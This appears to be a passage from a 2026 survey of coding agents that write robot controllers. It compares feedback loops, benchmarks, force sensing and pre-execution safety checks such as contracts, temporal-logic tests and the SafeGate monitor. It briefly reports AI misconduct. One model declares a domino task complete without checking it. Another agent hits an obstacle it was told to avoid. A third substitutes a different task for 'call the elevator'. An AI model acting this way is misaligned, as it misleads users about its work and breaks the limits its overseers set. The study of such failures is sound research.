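| Yes | No | No | The program |
| Yes | No | Yes | A primitive |

Finally, consider the reaction time. Let $v$ be the speed at which the relevant object or hand moves, $d$ the longest delay between a change and the program's response, and $e$ the error that the task can tolerate. The program reacts fast enough if

$$v\,d \le e.$$

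Each pull lasts a second, so the hand can move about 2 cm after it loses the handle. That is harmless here, but a block falling from 20 cm lands in about 0.2 seconds, well before the next check.

A program's command rate can be misleading because the program may read its sensors much less often than it sends commands. The original drawer code sends velocity messages at a nominal 20 per second, but it reads the sensors only between bursts of 20 messages, or about once a second.

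A slow loop can be good enough if nothing moves on its own. Another OpenRUA program lowers the hand 2 mm at a time, reads the wrist force after each step and stops if the force has changed by more than 1.5 newtons. The hand should travel no more than about 2 mm past the point of contact, however long each reading takes.

### Why a new layout does not settle the question

Robot benchmarks usually test robustness by changing the scene before the episode begins. LIBERO-PRO swaps the starting positions of objects or changes the instruction, and CaP-Bench places objects at random at every reset. These changes can expose a program that uses fixed coordinates, but a program that locates the objects once and then moves without checking again can still pass.

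In the notation of the first section, a look-then-move program computes its commands as $a_t = f(t, o_0)$ for a given task. A new layout changes the first observation $o_0$, so the commands change too. To test for later feedback, someone has to keep $o_0$ the same and change what follows. Suppose that two runs match until step $k$ and then differ because an object has moved. A look-then-move program sends the same commands in both:

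$$a_t = f(t, o_0) = a'_t \quad\text{for every } t.$$

If the commands differ after step $k$ and nothing else varies between runs, the program has used a later observation. Some motion planners choose paths partly at random, so a tester should fix the random seed or first measure how much undisturbed runs differ.

OpenRUA's results show that an agent can often succeed on changed layouts without feedback inside its programs. On six groups of LIBERO-PRO tasks, it succeeded in 91.8% of 600 episodes, but Chu and colleagues found a program with feedback in only 37% of them. More than half of all episodes therefore succeeded without a detected feedback program. The model could still look at new images between programs and correct mistakes itself.

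Changing the scene during the run is a better test, as in the simulated stacking task where the gripper dropped blocks at random. *RUIBench*, a benchmark of 30 manipulation tasks, also checks whether its tasks require later observations. A scripted solution with full information completed all 70 test cases. When it had to plan from the first image alone, it completed 4 of the 35 cases chosen for that check, each time by guessing. When it ignored changes during the episode, it completed 2 of 15.

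An agent that does well on those tasks must therefore use later observations, although the model rather than the program may be using them. Running the same check on LIBERO-PRO would show how many of its tasks a program can solve with a single observation.

### How often generated programs use feedback

Chu and colleagues count motion code as a feedback program if the agent wrote and ran it and a value derived from a sensor affects a motion argument, a loop condition or a branch. Code that reads a sensor but doesn't use the value in one of these ways does not count. The table gives the share of episodes with at least one feedback program.

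| Tasks | Typical motion commands per episode | Episodes that read the force sensor | Episodes with a feedback program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaP-Bench, five contact-rich tasks | 14 | 86% | 67% |
| CaP-Bench, lifting and stacking | 9 | 97% | 44% |
| LIBERO-PRO, six groups of tasks | 20 | 64% | 37% |
| LIBERO-PRO, long tasks | 26 | 44% | 54% |
| RoboCasa365 kitchen tasks | 50 | 63% | 71% |

In almost every episode of the lifting and stacking tasks, a program read the force sensor, but fewer than half of the episodes contained a program that used any sensor value to change what it did. Counting sensor calls would therefore have greatly overstated how much the programs used feedback.

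Across CaP-Bench and LIBERO-PRO, the share was 50.1%, or 752 of 1,500 episodes. The detector searched for patterns in the source code and execution logs, so it could miss feedback written indirectly. It could also overcount. The definition doesn't require the reading to come after the first movement, so it could include a script that locates a cup and then moves to it. Chu and colleagues describe programs that "repeatedly read sensor data", which suggests they meant something stricter.

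The definition also covers very different kinds of control. Before the drawer pull, Claude Opus 5's program steered the hand towards the handle. It multiplied the remaining position error by five and used the result, up to a limit, as a velocity. This is closed-loop control of the hand, but the target came from an earlier measurement, so the program wouldn't have followed the handle if the cabinet had moved. Loops that stream velocities like this appeared in only 3% to 12% of episodes, depending on the tasks. In a wiping task, another program checked for contact, ran through 153 fixed positions and read the force again afterwards, so the wipe itself had no force feedback.

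Sometimes feedback code runs but never has to respond. In the episode that Chu and colleagues plot for the nut-and-peg task, the program lowered the nut in seven stages and read the force after each. The vertical load stayed equal to the tool's weight and there was no sideways force, so the run doesn't show what the program would have done if the nut had caught on the peg.

Chu and colleagues suggest that access to force readings helps explain OpenRUA's 100% success on this task, compared with 0% to 9% for three earlier systems. Those systems also used different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the force readings.

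*RUIBench* instead measured the share of individual programs that observe the world after acting. The share was 54% for Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and 8% for OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra. Claude Code's programs were also longer, with a median of seven lines against one, and more of them contained a loop (58% against 10%). The programs that observed after acting did not necessarily use what they observed, since some may have only fetched an image for the model.

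Counts per program and per episode are hard to compare. If 8% of programs observe after acting and an episode contains 20 independent programs, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.92^{20} \approx 0.81.$$

The same agent could therefore score 8% by one measure and 81% by the other.

### Single actions, fixed sequences and programs

*RUIBench* also tested how much feedback inside a program helps. Claude Code attempted the same tasks by requesting one action per reply, by sending a fixed sequence of actions, and by writing a program that could observe and branch. A fixed sequence was an open-loop plan because it returned its results only at the end, though the model could look at the scene before sending the next one. Each cell below shows the number of successes in 18 episodes.

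| What the task requires | One action per reply | Fixed sequence | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using prior knowledge | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Following an example | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Exploring the scene | 12 | 13 | 16 |
| Responding to timed events | 9 | 10 | 13 |
| Making precise contact | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| All (of 90) | 52 (57.8%) | 59 (65.6%) | 68 (75.6%) |

Packing several actions into a reply produced seven more successes, and allowing observations and branches produced another nine. With 90 episodes per condition, either gain alone could be due to chance, but the pattern across tasks is plausible. Feedback added nothing in the group that includes the xylophone task, where the robot has already watched the sequence of notes being played. All nine extra successes from feedback came from the tasks that relied on prior knowledge, exploration or timing.

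Feedback did not help with precise contact either, perhaps because the cameras could not resolve the errors well enough. A 2 cm misalignment of a T-shirt, for example, covered only about eight pixels.

Programs outperformed single actions in simulation but not on a real arm. In simulated versions of five tasks, Claude Code succeeded in 67% of episodes with single actions and 90% with programs. On the real arm, with physical objects, it succeeded in 42% with single actions and 36% with programs. Depth measurements were noisier there and grasps slipped, so more of the steps needed checking. One program placed three dominoes without checking the gaps between them, and the model then reported the task complete.

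In a game of Simon Says where the robot had to reach a moving target, Codex instead wrote programs that tracked the target with new observations as they ran. They reached it in all five layouts when they could aim at points in the image. The same agent's median program was one line long, so average length is a poor guide to whether a particular program is closed-loop.

### When the world keeps moving

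OpenRUA, like HexaShell, pauses the simulated world while the model generates its response. The loops inside its programs run while simulated time passes, but the scores can't show whether the model itself would have reacted in time.

*RUIBench* counts every model reply as taking 8 seconds of simulated time, during which the robot holds still and other objects keep moving. This delay is close to the 75th percentile of 4,067 reply times measured from three models. Some events last only 16 to 20 seconds, enough for about two replies.

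Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied First Exam*, went further and ran some of the same tasks with and without pauses. Their benchmark has 1,156 simulated tasks, such as catching balls and playing badminton, with 47 robots. The main results cover 456 of the harder tasks. Each task has up to three settings.

| Setting | What the agent can observe | Resets | The world while the agent thinks |
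|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged | Full simulator state | Unlimited | Under the agent's control |
| Standard | The robot's sensors | None, unless the task allows some | Paused |
| Realtime | The robot's sensors | As in Standard | Keeps running |

In the Realtime setting, the agent or its program sends short batches of commands that replace those still waiting in a queue. If the queue runs out, the robot holds its last target. Simulations that need a lot of computing run at a fixed fraction of normal speed, which gives the agent somewhat more time than it would have on a real robot.

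The Realtime tests cover 54 tasks, each of which also has a Standard test. The three strongest agents all did worse on the Realtime tests, in which the world kept moving.

| Agent | Solved in Standard | Solved in Realtime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 23 of 54 | 17 of 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon in Antigravity CLI | 15 of 54 | 5 of 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 10 of 54 | 4 of 54 |

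Of the Realtime tests, 63% were not solved by any of the eight agents, compared with 50% of the Standard tests for the same tasks. Each agent had one attempt per test, so the two lowest-ranked agents in Realtime could easily swap places if the tests were repeated.

The setting also affected how agents worked. In 61% of sampled Standard attempts, the model sent one batch of commands at a time and looked at the result before sending the next. In the Realtime setting, 97% of attempts used a program, and in 82% the program ran the control loop. Another coding agent assigned these labels from the logs, so the shares are approximate, but the large difference suggests that agents can write closed-loop programs when the task requires them and often don't when the simulator waits.

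In a Realtime badminton match, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that located the shuttlecock with two cameras, predicted its flight and swung the racket. The model revised the program during pauses in play and won 11–4.

Hand-written control code did less well in humanoid robot soccer, where the agent had to control every joint. Across the Standard and Realtime settings, agents without a graphics processor wrote walking programs by hand and won none of 20 matches. Agents with a graphics processor and a training library won 4 of 20, each time with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. These agents also had an example of training in their instructions, so the hardware may not account for the whole difference.

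### Exact positions and repeated attempts

On the 391 tasks tested in both the Privileged and Standard settings, GPT-6 Astra solved 77% in Privileged but only 30% in Standard. To find out why, Wang and colleagues gave it some of the Privileged setting's advantages while it worked through the normal robot interface. In these runs, 50 of the 391 tasks used the Realtime setting, and the last column shows those separately.

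| What GPT-6 Astra could use | All 391 tasks | 50 Realtime tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's sensors | 28% | 30% |
| Sensors and exact object state | 45% | 38% |
| Sensors and unlimited resets | 53% | 64% |
| Sensors, exact state and resets | 68% | 80% |
| Full Privileged setting | 77% | 84% |

Unlimited resets helped the agent more than exact object state did, especially when the world kept moving. The agent could also save the simulator's state just before a difficult step and return to it. With resets alone, 66% of its successes came in an episode that began from a saved state, and only 14% came in the first episode.

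Exact state helped little with steps that needed a tight fit, an exact pose or contact with a moving object. Wang and colleagues compared later runs on 91 failures at such steps. A run with exact state solved 21% of them, a run with resets solved 36%, and a run with neither solved 19%. Exact state clearly helped with less precise steps, solving 34% of 97 failures compared with 14%. In precise work, practice at the movement seems to have helped GPT-6 Astra more than better information about where things were.

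A success after many resets is weaker evidence that a program uses feedback than a success on the first attempt. Every episode of a task starts from the same state, so if a ball follows the same path each time, the agent can use trial and error to find a fixed movement that catches it. Running the successful program on a different throw would help show whether it tracks the ball.

The scoring in the Privileged setting shows this problem. For most of its tests, the agent submits a recorded list of motor commands, and a separate program replays the list from the original starting state. The code that produced the list may have used feedback, but the list is an open-loop plan. Much of the benchmark's highest score therefore comes from plans whose commands would not change if someone moved the object halfway through.

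## Finding where generated controllers fail

Failed runs often look alike because the program ends with the robot's hand empty. The cause could be a wrong position, too much force or an undetected slip, and each needs a different repair. In Hu and colleagues' RoboDojo programs, perception and contact problems caused 62% of the failures. Contact problems are especially hard to diagnose because cameras show contact poorly.

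### Commands that ignore force

A position command sets where the hand should go but not how hard it should press. *GenCHiP* (Burns, Jain and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of wiping a surface. If the target is a few millimetres too high, the hand never touches the surface, and if it is a few millimetres too low, the arm presses hard enough to trigger a fault or damage itself. Inserting a peg also requires alignment, because a peg that lands beside the hole only presses on the surface.

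GenCHiP gave GPT-4 a move command with an adjustable stiffness. On contact, the hand behaves like a spring with damping and mass:

$$F = K_p(x_{\text{target}} - x) + K_d(\dot x_{\text{target}} - \dot x) + \Lambda(\ddot x_{\text{target}} - \ddot x).$$

Here $F$ is the contact force, $x$ is the hand's position, and $K_p$, $K_d$ and $\Lambda$ set the stiffness, damping and inertia. Once the hand stops, only the first term remains. If the target is 4 mm below a hard surface, a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre produces a force of 2 newtons, while 50,000 produces 200. The model could also end a move when the force passed a threshold, for example when a peg touched the board.

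Burns and colleagues took the best of five generated programs for each task and ran it ten times on a real arm.

| Task | Position commands | Fixed stiffness | Model sets stiffness and force limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert round peg | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Insert star-shaped peg | 0% | 70% | 80% |
| Insert half-pipe peg | 0% | 30% | 50% |
| Remove cable from channel | 40% | 80% | 90% |
| Put cable into channel | 0% | 30% | 100% |
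| Plug in connector | 0% | 20% | 90% |
| Plug in connector, position estimated by camera | 0% | 0% | 60% |

Most of the gain on the peg tasks came from a hand that yields on contact. The cable and connector tasks also needed suitable force limits, which GPT-4 could not work out alone. Without example commands, it scored 60% at removing the cable and 0% on the other three.

The half-pipe result shows how a logic error can look like an unreliable grip. The program turned the peg in only one direction as it searched for the hole, so it succeeded every time from one starting rotation and never from the other. Sorting the trials by starting position reveals this pattern, which isn't visible in the 50% average.

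These programs contained little feedback of their own. The prompt for removing the cable prohibited `if` statements and `while` loops, so the program was a fixed list of moves, some of which stopped at a force threshold. When GPT-4 wrote loops that read the force directly, they failed because the interface did not support them.

### The same agent with and without force data

Newer models can write force loops themselves. In *FORCA* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Fable 5 wrote programs for a real arm with a force sensor in its wrist. The programs could adjust the arm's motion 100 times a second, and the model studied the recorded forces before each revision. For comparison, the same agent also worked without force data at any stage. In both conditions, it had up to 20 runs and four hours to develop a program, which then ran ten times unchanged.

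One task was to open a transparent drawer, whose knob is hard to locate with a camera. The program with force data touched the knob at several points to correct its estimate before grasping. It opened the drawer in 10 of 10 trials, compared with 4 of 10 without force data. Force data reduced the average position error from 8.3 mm to 5.3 mm and the average angle error from 9.6 degrees to 1.0.

The difference was larger for a door handle, 10 of 10 compared with 1 of 10. These results come from one final program per condition, so luck during development may have contributed. The development logs show how specific problems appeared.

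| Force data? | What happened in the run | Cause | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Handle at 72.5°, door still latched | Grasp 21 mm off, and handle twisting in the fingers | Measure the handle's axis and press around it |
| Yes | Robot pulled a latched door | Program mistook resistance at 49.7° for the end of the handle's travel | Ignore stops before 65°, and pull only after the force drops |
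| Yes | Door opened, but the hand would not retreat | Leftover force reading | Reset the sensor after letting go |
| No | Commanded 35° turn moved the handle only 25° | Fingers flexed | Command a 70° turn |
| No | Handle turned fully, then slipped out during the pull | Weak hold on the handle | Hook the gripper around it, which did not solve the problem |

The 65-degree limit is specific to this handle, so another door might need a different limit even though the program responds to live force readings.

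Tan and colleagues removed force data from both the running program and the revision process, so the door and drawer results don't show how much each removal mattered. A wiping task gives better evidence about feedback during the run. Both agents first developed programs for wiping a marker line off a stationary vase. A person then held the vase and moved it while the unchanged programs ran. The program with force data removed 99% of the line from the stationary vase and 93% from the moving one. The other program relied on a path tuned to a fixed surface, and its score fell from 73% to 21%.

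A simplified loop for this kind of task might be:

```
while not finished():
    force = pressing_force()
    inward = gain * (target_force - force)
    forward = speed if force > minimum_force else 0
    send_velocity(inward, forward)
```

If contact weakens, the hand moves inward and stops advancing until contact returns. The agent added a similar pause after comparing gaps in a peeled cucumber with the force record. With force data, the final program peeled 81% of the intended strip, compared with 37% without it. The wrist sensor measures only the combined force, so it cannot show where on the fingers contact occurs.

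Feedback during a run can't help once an object has left the robot's control. In another task, the arm knocked a cube so that it slid to a target. The agent took 13 attempts to develop the first program, then an average of two revisions to adapt it when the object or surface changed.

### Cloth

A robot's hand can move correctly and still fold cloth badly, because the hand's position doesn't determine the fabric's shape. *GPT-Fabric* (2024) used GPT to choose where to grasp and release cloth. Some folds failed because the robot was off by 1 cm even after careful calibration, and others because corners were hidden under the fabric or the chosen release point was wrong. A log of hand positions alone isn't enough to detect any of these problems reliably.

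*Gemini Robotics* (2025) tested code that Gemini Robotics-ER, a Google model for reasoning about physical scenes, wrote without example solutions. The model averaged 53% across seven simulated tasks but scored 0% on folding a dress.

Learned policies have since done much better on clothes. *FoldNet* (Chen, Xiao and Wang, 2025) trained a policy on 15,000 simulated demonstrations, including recoveries from failed folds, and it succeeded in 75% of real-world trials. Published results for generated code remain weak. In the URAI comparison, neither approach folded clothes in more than 2 of 10 trials. The garments and robots differ between the studies, so these figures don't measure the exact gap.

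### Failures that no check catches

A loop can't correct a failure it doesn't detect. The program moves on to the next step, perhaps with an empty gripper, and may report success at the end. Comparing the program's recorded checks with an independent view of the scene can locate the first check that gave a wrong result.

In FailBench, Navasardyan and colleagues found that detectors did well when an object had visibly moved but struggled when success depended on contact. For example, whether a peg is fully inserted may affect only a few dozen pixels. The best vision-based detector, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77.

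Several obvious remedies helped little. Wrong answers tended to have longer reasoning than correct ones. A majority vote of the three best detectors scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best detector alone. Cropping the images to the relevant area corrected 223 judgments but introduced 160 new errors, a net gain of about two percentage points.

The detectors used only images, although four of the benchmark's sources had also recorded force or sound. Those signals could help. For example, FORCA's door program waited for a drop in force before pulling, and that drop is easier to measure than the state of a latch hidden inside the door.

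Learned policies can miss failures too. *RoboDuo* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a vision-language-action model (VLA) may drop an object and carry on to the placing motion, because its training demonstrations rarely include recoveries. Their system lets a VLA attempt the whole task, then checks the result. If the result fails the check, generated code passes the remaining steps to a second VLA trained on short movements, with up to three tries per step.

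RoboDuo raised success on long tasks in LIBERO from 93.6% to 96.2% with one VLA. On a real robot arranging fruit, success rose from 11 to 16 of 30 trials, a difference that could be due to chance. RoboDuo can't supply skills that both VLAs lack. With a weaker VLA on LIBERO-PRO, it raised average success only from 5.0% to 5.7%.

### Pushing a T-shaped block

Push-T is a standard simulated task in which a robot uses a single point to push a T-shaped block onto a target outline. It suits code well because the block's motion depends mostly on geometry. A push through the block's centre mainly moves it, while an off-centre push also turns it.

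In *Revisiting the "Push-T" Robot Manipulation Task with Agentic Robotics*, Xie, Chen and Goldberg (2026) had Claude Code develop a controller that makes a short push, measures the block again and plans the next push. The camera-based version also compares the predicted and observed rotation after each push and adjusts its friction estimate.

| Controller | Success | Average final overlap with target | Average steps |
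|---|---|---|---|
| Released Diffusion Policy checkpoint | 62.5% | 87.4% | 224 |
| Generated code, camera images | 97.2% | 94.2% | 170 |
| Generated code, exact positions | 100% | 96.8% | 120 |

Success required 95% overlap, so the learned policy often came close without passing. The paper reports 200 test cases, but 97.2% of 200 is not a whole number, so the percentage may come from a different number of runs.

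The learned policy was trained on 200 human demonstrations. Xie and colleagues tested an existing version rather than training the strongest policy available, so the result shows that generated code can solve Push-T without demonstrations, but not that it beats every learned method. The agent did have access to the simulator's source code, which it could study. Developing these controllers, along with versions for all 26 letters and two simulated arms, took about 221 hours and $1,500 to $2,000 in model use.

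A real arm would add calibration errors, delays and uneven friction. Such differences can matter a great deal. *ACE-CaP-0*'s charger program, developed only in simulation, failed in every real trial.

### Household tasks with a humanoid

*BiGym 2.0* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on a simulated humanoid that has to keep its balance while using its hands. Every method received the same small camera images and controlled the robot through the same walking controller. The learned policies trained on 60 demonstrations per task. The coding agents saw one demonstration and could practise for 101,000 steps, or at most about 34 minutes of robot time.

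The table includes two learned policies: π0.5, a VLA trained beforehand on many robot tasks, and ACT, which imitates demonstrations of a single task.

| Task | π0.5 | ACT | Code by Claude Opus 5.5 | Code by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach two targets at once | 58% | 30% | 78% | 89% |
| Move box to counter | 19% | 61% | 71% | 54% |
| Close dishwasher | 79% | 93% | 33% | 100% |
| Move one plate | 65% | 60% | 20% | 14% |
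| Move two plates | 68% | 39% | 15% | 16% |
| Load cups | 92% | 56% | 28% | 21% |
| Mean of all nine tasks | 75% | 68% | 61% | 65% |

The programs did best at reaching with both hands, where they corrected each arm separately. GPT-6 Astra's reaching programs found the target in a wrist camera's image and moved the shoulder in proportion to the target's distance from the desired point. Its drawer-closing programs replayed a fixed joint sequence without using camera images and still succeeded in 99% of trials, since that task is easy enough for an open-loop plan.

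Results varied widely between development sessions. Claude Opus 5.5's 33% success rate at closing the dishwasher is consistent with one session that solved the task every time and two that never did. A person could keep the successful program, so the average understates what several sessions can produce.

Better tools removed some weaknesses. In separate sessions on an earlier version of the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra also received larger images, camera calibration and functions for calculating arm movements. Its mean score rose from 53% to 76%, and its success rate at loading cups rose from 32% to 85%. Its success rate at moving a single plate barely rose, from 39% to 41%, which suggests that better geometry did not solve the grasping or contact problems in that task. The 76% is not directly comparable with π0.5's 75% because the benchmark version and camera images differed.

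### A wrong instruction in LIBERO-PRO

On the standard LIBERO tasks, learned policies and generated programs can both score about 98%. Published results on LIBERO-PRO, which changes those tasks, appeared to show a large advantage for programs. Part of that advantage came from an error in how the benchmark tested learned policies.

LIBERO-PRO's official procedure takes each policy's instruction from a file name. When the benchmark changes the task, the file name still describes the original one. A policy could therefore follow its instruction perfectly and still fail, because the scoring code checks the new task. Wang and colleagues point out in *RoboDuo* that this forces scores on changed tasks close to zero.

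They tested π0.5 again using the instruction that matched the scoring rule.

| Task group | Objects swapped, published | Objects swapped, retested | Task changed, published | Task changed, retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 20% | 63.6% | 1% | 60.6% |
| Object | 17% | 20.0% | 1% | 25.2% |
| Goal | 38% | 39.0% | 0% | 24.2% |
| Long | 8% | 12.6% | 1% | 11.2% |

The wrong instruction does not explain every increase. Swapping objects doesn't change the requested task, yet the score for spatial tasks with swapped objects rose from 20% to 63.6%. The retest used a different trained version of π0.5, which probably accounts for some of the increase.

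The correction can change which system scores higher. On the six groups that exclude long tasks, CaP-Agent0 averaged 18.2%, which is above the 12.8% average of the published π0.5 scores but below the 38.8% average of the retested version. A second version, trained on more LIBERO tasks, reached 47.5%, slightly above the 45.0% that Elmaaroufi and colleagues reported for their frozen programs. Their comparison also used earlier π0.5 results that were almost zero whenever the instruction changed, which is what the error would produce.

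The strongest coding agents still lead. OpenRUA scored 91.8% on six LIBERO-PRO groups, although its model could inspect the scene and write new code during each episode. The survey by Li and colleagues concludes that programs do better in reported studies when a task's structure changes. That conclusion still has support, but comparisons based on the original LIBERO-PRO scores exaggerate the advantage.

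### Which approach leads now

Code has the advantage when a program can measure the relevant quantities and a person could state the rule for using them, as in Push-T or reaching with two hands. Tasks such as opening doors and wiping surfaces also suit code if the robot has a force sensor. FORCA did not include a learned policy, so its results show that force data helps, but not that code outperforms learned control.

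A learned policy is the better choice for folding clothes, and for moving plates with a humanoid when the interface is as limited as BiGym 2.0's. These tasks depend on details of shape and contact that are hard to describe with a few measurements.

Combining the two works well for long tasks made of familiar movements, provided the code can reliably check the result of each movement.

Newer models changed several findings during 2026. Models went from almost always failing to fit a nut over a peg to almost always succeeding. Ready-made perception and grasping functions also became less important for the best models. *RLE-BENCH* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that these functions helped most models in kitchen tasks such as opening a refrigerator and turning on a stove, but GPT-6 Astra did well without them and sometimes did worse with them. In BiGym 2.0, however, GPT-6 Astra benefited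 greatly from tools when it otherwise had only tiny images and direct joint control.

The verdict on LIBERO-PRO changed for a different reason. The learned policies had received the wrong instructions. There is no comparable evidence of a change for contact failures that only a camera can detect, because FailBench did not include the newest models.

The boundary between learned controllers and controllers written as code is also becoming less clear. In a position-estimation task in RLE-BENCH, GPT-6 Astra trained a small neural network for its program to use when depth readings were unreliable. A coding agent can therefore train part of a controller on data and write the rest as ordinary code.

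## Checking and limiting a program before and during a run

A success rate of 95% leaves open what the robot does in the other 5% of runs. It may stop with an empty gripper, or it may push too hard or hit something nearby. A fixed list of ten steps has only one course for a reviewer to read, but a program with feedback can have many:

```
for item in five_objects:
    for attempt in range(3):
        grasp(item)
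        if holding(item): break
    if holding(item): place_in_box(item)
    else:             skipped.append(item)
```

The robot grasps each object on the first, second or third try, or skips it. With four outcomes per object, five objects give $4^5 = 1{,}024$ possible runs, before counting differences in sensor readings.

Trial runs test some of these paths more often than others. If each grasp succeeds 70% of the time, independently of the others, the robot skips at least one object in about 13% of runs. Ten trial runs then have a one-in-four chance of never reaching the last line, so they could easily miss a bug there.

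### What reading the code can establish

A reviewer can read the six lines that produce all 1,024 courses instead of going through the courses one by one. Those lines show that the program calls `grasp` at most 15 times and never checks whether a person is nearby. A reviewer can't read the weights of a neural policy in this way.

The code doesn't show whether `holding` gives the right answer or how hard `grasp` squeezes. If `grasp` runs a vision-language-action model (VLA), its motions are as hard to predict from the code as those of any other neural policy. Reviewers also miss errors. Tsui, Fang and Hwu had Claude write scripts for simulated robots in *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026), and they warn that readable scripts aren't guaranteed to be safe or to be reviewed reliably.

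A model's code is stronger evidence of how an agent will behave than its written reasoning. In *SafeHarness*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested a coding agent that had been instructed not to touch an obstacle. The agent discussed the obstacle in its reasoning but still hit it in most episodes.

Automated checks can do part of the reviewer's work, but each one relies on a simplified picture of the world.

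| Check | What a pass guarantees | What it assumes about the world |
|---|---|---|
| Contract on skills and operators | The program calls only permitted skills, with valid arguments | Nothing, because it examines only the program |
| Temporal properties in symbolic simulation | Actions come in the right order in each test world | Every feasible action works |
| Solver check of a plan | No predicted step breaks a stated rule | Each action has exactly its modelled effect |
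| Route check | The planned route stays outside a box around the obstacle | The box is in the right place |

### A contract on what the program may call

In *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent*, Salfity, Anderson and Pryor (2026) had models write behaviour trees, which are programs whose nodes run skills in sequence, test conditions or choose fallbacks. The model first retrieved a contract from the robot's software that lists the available skills, the arguments they accept and the permitted control operators. The software rejected any tree that broke the contract and returned the error so the model could try again.

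Valid trees often failed. On 50 simulated tasks with varied wording, the small open model Gemma 4 eventually wrote a valid tree every time, but only 25 succeeded. Another 15 failed while running, and 10 finished without achieving the goal. Adding templates for common patterns, such as searching several places in turn, raised successes to 41. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 45 tasks without templates and 48 with them.

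The contract also didn't stop models from substituting a different task. The models refused between five and seven of ten requests that the robot had no skills for. One answer to "call the elevator" was a valid tree that made the robot drive somewhere and wait.

People can test every branch of a small tree. Salfity and colleagues tested all the logical paths of their trees on a real mobile robot. One request was for the robot to go to an elevator, retry if it failed, and return after three attempts, so they blocked its way three times and watched it go back. Testing a program with 1,024 paths this way would take far too long.

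### Testing the order of actions

A program can be wrong even if its final answer is correct. If a robot has to count the conference rooms that have no markers, a program could report the right number without sending the robot to any of them. RoboEval, a benchmark from *Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots* (Hu, Lucchetti and colleagues, 2023), therefore checks the sequence of actions.

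Its simulator has no physics. A world is a list of rooms, objects and people, with the answers those people will give. RoboEval runs the program in several such worlds and tests each record of actions against a formula in temporal logic, which describes the order of events. In one task, the robot must ask Alice whether she wants lunch and, if she does, tell her to meet the user in the lobby. Let $g$ be going to her office, $a$ asking about lunch and $s$ telling her to come to the lobby, and let $F$ mean "now or later". If Alice says yes, the record must satisfy

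$$F\big(g \land F(a \land F s)\big).$$

If she says no, it must satisfy

$$F(g \land F a) \;\land\; \neg F\big(g \land F(a \land F s)\big).$$

A program that always invites her passes in the first world and fails in the second, so the test needs both.

RoboEval has 16 tasks, each phrased five ways, and every model wrote 50 programs per phrasing. GPT-4 failed all 50 times on one of the 80 prompts, and StarCoder, a small open model, failed all 50 times on 39. Many programs failed on prompts containing "come back and tell me" because they had not stored the robot's starting place. Current models would probably avoid most of these errors.

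Passing a test shows only that a program works in the worlds tested. In another RoboEval task, the robot visits every office, offers each person it finds four snacks and counts the savoury choices. With ten offices, each either empty or occupied by someone who picks one of the four snacks, there are $5^{10}$, or almost ten million, possible worlds. RoboEval tests four of them. Hu, Lucchetti and colleagues suggest trying a program in five randomly sampled worlds before running it on a real robot, and asking for a new program if it crashes. A bug that crashes the program in 10% of worlds would go undetected 59% of the time.

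Physics simulators can test grasps and collisions too, but their results don't always transfer to real hardware. Li and colleagues describe a controller for robotic endoscopy that seemed to work when replayed on recorded data. On the real device, all 16 insertion attempts failed, each ending in an emergency stop.

### Hazard rules and a solver

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which checks the user's command before any plan exists. A language model lists possible hazards from the task, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving. The system matches these hazards to human-written safety templates, then uses fixed rules to accept the command, reject it or ask for more information.

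SafeGate accepted most safe commands and no unsafe ones on a benchmark its developers created. The table compares it with GPT-4o, which judged each command directly, and two earlier systems that enforce stated constraints.

| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% |

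The benchmark had only 100 unsafe commands, so SafeGate's true error rate could still be around 3%. SafeGate also asked for clarification on only 28% of the ambiguous commands, compared with 91% for GPT-4o. RoboGuard's 39% may partly reflect its different purpose. In its own tests, which used malicious instructions, RoboGuard cut the execution of unsafe plans from over 92% to below 3%.

The solver comes later and played no part in these scores. For an accepted command, SafeGate compiles a contract of invariants that must always hold, guards that must hold before particular actions, and conditions that abort the run. If the robot is bringing hot coffee to a child, an invariant might require the cup to stay upright. A planner then writes a list of actions $a_1, \dots, a_L$, and the verifier predicts the state after each one:

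$$s_0 \xrightarrow{a_1} s_1 \xrightarrow{a_2} \cdots \xrightarrow{a_L} s_L.$$

Obi and colleagues use the solver Z3 to test every predicted state against the contract. This works well for an open-loop plan, which has one predicted sequence of states. The five-object program would need the same test for all 1,024 sequences, or a more general proof about the loop. The paper reports only qualitative results for this stage, from trials on a real robot.

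The contract also applies during the run, but the monitor checks it only before and after each action. So if a child steps in front of the robot during a long movement, the monitor may not respond until the movement ends.

A solver can't check whether the rules describe what people want. Li and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated task descriptions into formal planning problems. A planner could solve 94.4% of the problems, but only 24.8% meant the same as the original descriptions.

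### Looking before an irreversible step

A plan can pass every logical test and still fail because the robot lacks a fact, such as whether a drawer is locked. Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies*, built NeSyRo to find such gaps before the main program runs. After a solver has compared the program with a specification written by the model, NeSyRo gives each skill call $f$ a score:

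$$\text{confidence}(f) = C(f) \times L(f).$$

$C(f)$ is a language model's estimate of how plausible the call is. $L(f)$ is 1 if a planner finds that the call's preconditions hold given the robot's current information, and 0 otherwise. If the score is too low, the model writes a short probing program, such as one that checks the drawer. The probe must pass the same checks before it runs, and its result is then used to revise the main program.

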